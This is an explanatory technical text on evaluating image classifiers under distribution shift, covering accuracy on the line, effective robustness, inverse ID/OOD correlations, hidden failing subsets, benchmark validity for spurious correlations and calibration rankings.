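An accuracy of 60% is poor on a task with two equally common classes but good on one with 1,000, where guessing gets 0.1% right. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1 gives 0.20 for the first task and 0.60 for the second. This adjusts for the number of classes but not for blurry images or vague labels. A more demanding baseline than guessing is the out-of-distribution accuracy of ordinary models that do equally well on in-distribution data.

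Miller and colleagues measured this baseline with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. For each pair of datasets, they converted every model's ID and OOD accuracies to the probit scale, then plotted OOD against ID. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% about 2.

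The probit conversion matters because a straight line in raw accuracy can't continue past 100%. Suppose a shift lowers every model's probit value by 0.5.

| ID accuracy | ID probit | OOD probit | OOD accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 40% | 20 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63% | 17 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% | 12 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 97% | 2 |

The drop in accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 2, but the models still lie on a straight line on the probit scale. The smaller drop is therefore not evidence that the 99% model is unusually robust.

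The table below gives R² for some of the published experiments. R² is the share of the variation in OOD probit values that a straight line accounts for.

| Training data | OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected photographs) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
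| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result shows that a worst-group metric can also follow a line. On CIFAR-10, training for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing a model's settings moved models along the line.

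A high R² is weaker evidence for choosing between two good models than it appears, because R² depends on how much the models differ. If a developer's candidates varied only a tenth as much in ID probit accuracy as the satellite models did, the same scatter around the same line would give an R² of about 0.38. On some datasets, ID and OOD accuracy barely follow a linear trend. Among models with 95% ID accuracy on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

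### Effective robustness

Where a line exists, evaluators can ask whether a training method does better than the line predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. They fit the line to standard models only, leaving out those whose developers had tried to make them robust. The accuracies in the next table are their example, and the prediction comes from the line used above.

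| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| OOD accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 63% | 78% |
| Effective robustness | +12 points | −2 points |

Model A's training method is worth studying because it might give excellent results with a stronger model. But someone who has to deploy one of the two models on the new data should still choose B, which is slightly more accurate on that data.

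Bad models can also have high effective robustness. A coin toss between two classes has 50% accuracy on both datasets. If the same line extends that far, it predicts 31% OOD accuracy, which gives the coin toss an effective robustness of +19 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of a model with the new training method minus that of the same model without it. The two measures can have opposite signs in practice. Taori and colleagues took models trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to images and tested them on small differences between video frames. On one dataset, effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, while relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. The models lost less accuracy than the line predicted, mainly because they were less accurate to begin with.

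Across 204 ImageNet models, training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. But the gains on newly collected photographs and similar datasets were small, at most 2.1 points for the models that Taori and colleagues single out, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Robustness to artificial changes such as blur at best weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts.

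### How the line depends on the models and data

The quality of the baseline depends on the choice of models and test sets. With the wildlife photographs, pre-trained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. A pre-trained model could therefore appear robust or ordinary depending on which group supplied the baseline.

Models trained on different datasets are harder to compare, because they have no common ID test set. Suppose one model was trained on ImageNet and another on YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr. Each gets 75% on test images from its own source and 50% on images from the other's, and both get 55% on a third dataset. If the evaluator uses the ImageNet test set as the baseline, the YFCC model seems more robust, because it reaches the same OOD accuracy despite a lower ID accuracy on that test set. Using the YFCC test set reverses the ranking. *Effective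 Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) reports such contradictory conclusions for real models. It proposes predicting OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once, which replaces the line with a surface.

The way a test set is selected can also make the relationship between ImageNet accuracy and OOD accuracy nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on this set, while among more accurate models, OOD accuracy rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. A single straight line fitted to all the models would have given a false baseline for most of them.

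### Whether calibration follows a line

A line that perfectly predicted OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy would still not determine calibration, which also depends on how far confidence falls. But measuring average OOD confidence requires no labels, so an evaluator who trusts a published line can subtract the predicted accuracy from the measured confidence to get a rough estimate of the signed calibration gap. Any error in the predicted accuracy carries over in full, which rules the method out for data like Camelyon17, where the line predicts OOD accuracy poorly.

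The correlation between accuracy and calibration that Minderer and colleagues found on shifted data is regular enough in some model families to fit a power law:

ECE = a × (error rate)^k

If k = 1.5, for example, a family with an ECE of 0.02 at 10% error would have an ECE of 0.16 at 40% error. The constants differed between families, so they describe a family's calibration better than one ECE on one dataset does. Some correlation is inevitable because random noise in a model's outputs raises both ECE and error. The curve also requires the OOD error rate, so it doesn't show that a model's ID calibration predicts its OOD calibration. The rankings that Wenzel and colleagues and Lehmann and colleagues compared are more direct evidence on that question, and they give little reason to expect a linear relationship under severe shifts.

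A metric can still rank models well under a shift that leaves them poorly calibrated. Yu and colleagues found that calibration error rose greatly when ImageNet models were tested on artworks and cartoons, and that it was much higher still on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. Yet accuracy estimates based on agreement between networks ranked models slightly better on RxRx1 (a rank correlation of 0.979) than on the artworks (0.926).

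### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

A model that relies on image backgrounds can gain in-distribution (ID) accuracy and lose out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy if the backgrounds are swapped between classes in the OOD data. For a long time, researchers reported almost no such cases in real data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed these cases by comparing too narrow a selection of models.

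Their main experiment used ten networks, pre-trained on Camelyon17, that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the final layer of each network with ten further seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models. They then trained another 24,000 with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. For nearly every network, the ordinary models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, though over a narrow range. The pattern was clear among the more varied models, where OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

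When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models from the tenth epoch and plotted all ten networks together, the trade-off disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, because the differences between networks hid the trend within each. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch and found them all on one rising line. Both findings can be right, since the shifts are very different.

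Four of five further datasets also showed inverse correlations, including Waterbirds and a set of abstracts of scientific papers from different years. The OOD metric for Waterbirds was worst-group accuracy, so its inverse correlation is partly the familiar trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy.

Choosing models by ID accuracy alone can exclude those with better OOD accuracy. If a network has 93% ID and 78% OOD accuracy after three epochs, and 95% and 70% after ten, this rule selects the model from the tenth epoch and leaves the better OOD model out of the comparison. A study that discards such models also can't detect an inverse correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, because the remaining models all have nearly the same ID accuracy.

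Teney and colleagues suggest that a rising line goes with mild shifts, a vertical band with larger ones, a falling line with larger ones still, and uniformly poor OOD accuracy with the most extreme. They call this ordering informal, and they can't say how common falling lines are. The trade-off is also not inevitable. On Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

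Spurious features can make the correlation negative, but so can noisy data combined with many irrelevant features, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself identify the cause.

### Shifts too mild to expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the leading benchmarks for spurious correlations can't test whether a model relies on them, because the spurious feature remains useful after the shift.

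An example with coloured digits shows why. Suppose a digit's colour indicates the right label in 90% of training images, while its shape indicates it in 75% of both training and test images. The table gives the accuracy of a model that uses only colour and of one that uses only shape.

| | ID data (colour right 90% of the time) | Mild shift (80%) | Reversal (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour model | 90% | 80% | 10% |
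| Shape model | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Under the mild shift, the model with higher ID accuracy still has higher OOD accuracy, as accuracy on the line would predict. An evaluator who saw only the first two columns would recommend the colour model. That model loses its advantage once colour indicates the correct label less than 75% of the time, which can happen without the correlation reversing completely.

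Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a spurious feature. They prove that under these conditions, "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, disappears. They audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show this pattern. For future benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural events that sharply change a correlation, such as a pandemic.

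The choice of training domains matters too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes experiments on coloured digits in which standard algorithms did well where colour was helpful and badly where it was misleading. Adding a training domain with misleading colours nearly closed the gap between the worst and the median domain, while adding another with helpful colours left it wide. A method's worst-case accuracy on this benchmark therefore depends heavily on whether its training data include a domain where colour is misleading.

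*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports the advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is sound for testing whether a model relies on shortcuts, such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, but it would be a mistake as a general rule. A hospital replacing a scanner may face a shift under which better ID accuracy helps, and a benchmark with accuracy on the line would then be more realistic. The proof also shows only that a shift that exposes shortcuts breaks the line. Noise or a very severe shift can break it too, so the absence of a line doesn't establish that a benchmark tests for shortcuts.

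### Subsets that the average hides

Even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy on a benchmark, it may still contain many images on which the better models do worse. For example, 800 of 1,000 OOD images might resemble the training data, while the other 200 contain a misleading spurious feature.

| | ID accuracy | 800 ordinary images | 200 misleading images | All OOD images |
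|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 78% | 50% | 72% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 86% | 40% | 77% |

The overall figures rise with ID accuracy, and the misleading images are invisible unless someone has labelled them as a group. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such subsets without group labels. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

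1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data and measure their ID accuracy.
2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Fix the size S of the subset to look for.
4. Give each OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to S.

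The next table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower in each dataset.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
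| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS (photographs and art) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

In the most striking case, models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all the OOD images but −0.60 on the selected 77%. The share of normal X-rays was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), so label shift doesn't explain the difference. The subset did differ significantly in patients' sex and race, in how often medical devices were visible, and in how common some conditions of the lining of the lungs were.

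### Whether the search created the subsets

A search through the enormous number of possible subsets of 71,433 images might find a negative correlation by luck. If each image's apparent trend were only chance, the selected images would behave like any others when new models were tested on them. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used separate models for selecting the images, tuning the method and measuring the final correlation. When the final test used architectures that had played no part in the selection, such as vision transformers after selecting with ResNets, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusion remained the same.

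In other checks, random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, so OODSelect is not merely picking hard cases. It is also not picking the images least like the training data, since choosing by distance from the training images failed to find the negative correlations. The results held for a rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outlying models, and searches for subsets of different sizes returned many of the same images.

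These controls make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how many images are responsible or why. Correlation measures how tightly accuracy follows a trend, not how steep the trend is. If better models do worse on 5,000 images, adding 50,000 that every model gets right gives a subset of 55,000 with much the same negative correlation. So the 77% is not the share of X-rays on which better models do worse.

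The decline on the subset may also be small. The subset contains 77% of the images, so overall accuracy can rise only if accuracy on the other 23% rises more than three times as fast as accuracy on the subset falls. If accuracy on the 23% rises by 40 points from the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy on the subset can fall by at most 12 points.

Wrong labels could also explain this pattern. When an X-ray of a healthy patient is labelled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Two models that correctly classify 70% and 90% of such images would score 30% and 10%. Testing on held-out models can't rule this out, because new models would show the same pattern. The check on the most misclassified images tests only for general difficulty. Having radiologists relabel a random sample from the subset would help show whether wrong labels are the cause.

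Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on these tasks, and found positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets. These correlations don't prove that the models are robust, since both datasets may have been new to them, or both may have been in their training data. They do show that a subset is difficult for a particular population of models rather than for every model. The evidence supports the more cautious wording in the abstract of the conference version, that the usual positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, rather than the "is often" of another version.

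### Why benchmarks rank methods differently

Which training method works best against spurious correlations also depends on the benchmark. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published. DFR, which retrains a network's final layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, the photographs with changed backgrounds. The spread of scores was similar on both benchmarks, so the difference in ranking was not due to one benchmark being too easy to separate the methods.

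Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training (ERM) should do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no gap to fix. Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. The benchmark should also agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones, a property they call convergent validity.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the true labels in the worst test group:

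K = log [P(true labels | reweighted model) / P(true labels | ERM model)]

If the reweighted model gives an image a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gives it 0.3, the image contributes ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 to K. A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. Unlike a count of how often the label and the other attribute occur together, K also reflects how easily the model can learn each. In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose as the link between bird and background grew stronger and fell when noise obscured the background.

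| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups under ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (photographs and their backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
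| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so higher is better. ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, and MultiNLI fails the last. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which may explain its conflict with Waterbirds, since methods that discourage shortcuts address a problem that is mostly absent from NICO++.

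*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds each have a simple spurious feature whose link to the label changes strongly, which favours methods that use group information, but subtler shifts may not favour them. Its experiments also show that more training data can shrink a method's advantage. A method that discourages the use of colour beat ERM by 5.5 points with 500 coloured digits and by 1.5 points with 2,000.

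K is a difference in log loss, so a few very confident errors by the ERM model can inflate it. It also requires group labels, and its values can't be compared between image and language models. Testing for convergent validity is partly circular, because several benchmarks with the same flaw could agree with one another and pass.

Bell and colleagues suggest that developers compute K for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this rule on eight datasets against always using the method with the best average over all benchmarks (Group DRO) or over the valid ones (ReSample, which trains more often on examples from small groups). The closest-benchmark rule gave the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the eight datasets, including one tie, but its average was 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for Group DRO and 72.3% for ReSample. A single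 bad choice on MetaShift lost 7.7 points and outweighed its wins. ReSample had a slight advantage because most of these datasets had helped to select it, but the results hardly show that choosing by the closest benchmark works better than using a method that does fairly well everywhere.

When scores are close, the top-ranked method can differ even between nearly identical benchmarks. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and both benchmarks have a K of 1.32. In their own runs, a method called LISA came first on Waterbirds and simple reweighting came first on Citybirds, but the two were only 0.3 points apart on Waterbirds. With 1,000 images in the worst group, each accuracy would have a standard error of about one point, so that gap is too small to show which method is better.

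### Calibration rankings on different datasets

Developers sometimes choose a network design because it was well calibrated on a standard dataset. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether good calibration belongs to a design, using a large public collection of small image networks. The main comparison covered 6,466 designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and tiny images. Because a new network was trained for each dataset, this comparison does not show what happens when one trained network meets new data.

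A model's ranking by expected calibration error (ECE) on one benchmark mostly doesn't carry over to another. The ECE ranking on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the ranking on CIFAR-100 and none with the ranking on a small version of ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and the small ImageNet was negative. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and the small ImageNet, which both have many classes, agreed somewhat better. Results for eleven vision transformers were similar.

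Rankings were unstable even on one dataset. On CIFAR-10, a network's ECE before temperature scaling barely predicted its rank afterwards. After scaling, ECE doubled with 100 bins and grew fivefold with 500, and the rankings with 100 and 500 bins barely agreed. Sampling noise is the likely reason, because temperature scaling removes most of the real differences and leaves the noise. The definition of the metric also mattered. On the small ImageNet, class-wise ECE with equal-mass bins was negatively correlated with other common calibration metrics.

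The relationship between accuracy and calibration also depended on which networks Tao and colleagues included. Among networks with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but this pattern disappeared when all the networks were included. Anyone who claims that accuracy and calibration improve together, or that they conflict, needs to specify the range of models the claim is based on.

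### A procedure for comparing results

Before comparing values across benchmarks, an evaluator should remove differences caused by how the metric is measured. For calibration error, this means using the same formula, bins and number of test cases on every benchmark, and estimating a separate noise floor for each. For worst-group accuracy, it means using benchmarks with similar numbers of groups and similar group sizes. If the benchmarks can't be matched in these ways, the evaluator can compare models within each benchmark but not values across benchmarks.

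Training conditions need the same care. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for handling new domains on seven datasets under the same conditions, and found that carefully tuned ERM did as well as the best of them. They consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing the final model. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), their work showed that most of the earlier reported gains came from inconsistent testing. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that their procedure still doesn't settle which pre-trained networks researchers may start from, and a network that has already seen images like the test data has an unfair advantage.

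The results should then appear separately for each benchmark before anyone averages them. Suppose two methods have these worst-group accuracies:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 88% | 50% | 76% |
| Method B | 88% | 86% | 60% | 78% |

Method B has the better average but does worse on two of the three benchmarks. If the worst group in benchmark 3 has only 40 cases, the 10-point difference there has a standard error of about 11 points. That alone gives B's two-point lead in the average a standard error of nearly four points.

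Raw averages are most influenced by the benchmark on which methods differ most. In Bell and colleagues' results, methods varied about ten times as much on CheXpert as on ImageNetBG, so an average of the two would mostly reflect CheXpert. Averaging ranks ignores the size of differences, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 20. A reasonable compromise is to leave out benchmarks that fail the validity requirements, report each method's gain over ERM on the rest, and give the worst result next to the average. Dropping the invalid benchmarks changed the overall winner from Group DRO to ReSample, which did better on six of nine datasets.

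Comparisons of two models should take into account that both were tested on the same cases. Suppose one model is right on 82% of 1,000 images and the other on 80%. On 40 images only the better model is right, and on 20 only the other is. Pairing the results by image gives the two-point difference a standard error of 0.8 points. Treating them as independent would give 1.8 points and hide a probable improvement. To put intervals on a whole ranking, the evaluator can resample the test cases many times, score all the models on each sample, and record how much each model's rank varies.

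Correlations between benchmarks need intervals too. With 22 methods, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.76, even if we treat the methods as independent. Noise in the scores also pulls such correlations towards zero. To check for this, we can split one benchmark at random and compare the methods' rankings on the two halves. If the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 with another benchmark is no evidence that the benchmarks measure different things.

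Evaluators should give the most weight to the benchmark closest to the intended use. Two sets of chest X-rays can pose quite different problems, so similar subject matter is not enough. Evaluators should ask what will change, whether a shortcut will become useless or misleading, how common each class and group will be, and which models are realistic candidates. If the model may have learned to look for chest tubes, the benchmark should include sick patients without tubes and healthy patients with them. If no public benchmark is close to the intended use, a few hundred labelled cases from the new site are likely to be a better guide than an average over many public benchmarks.
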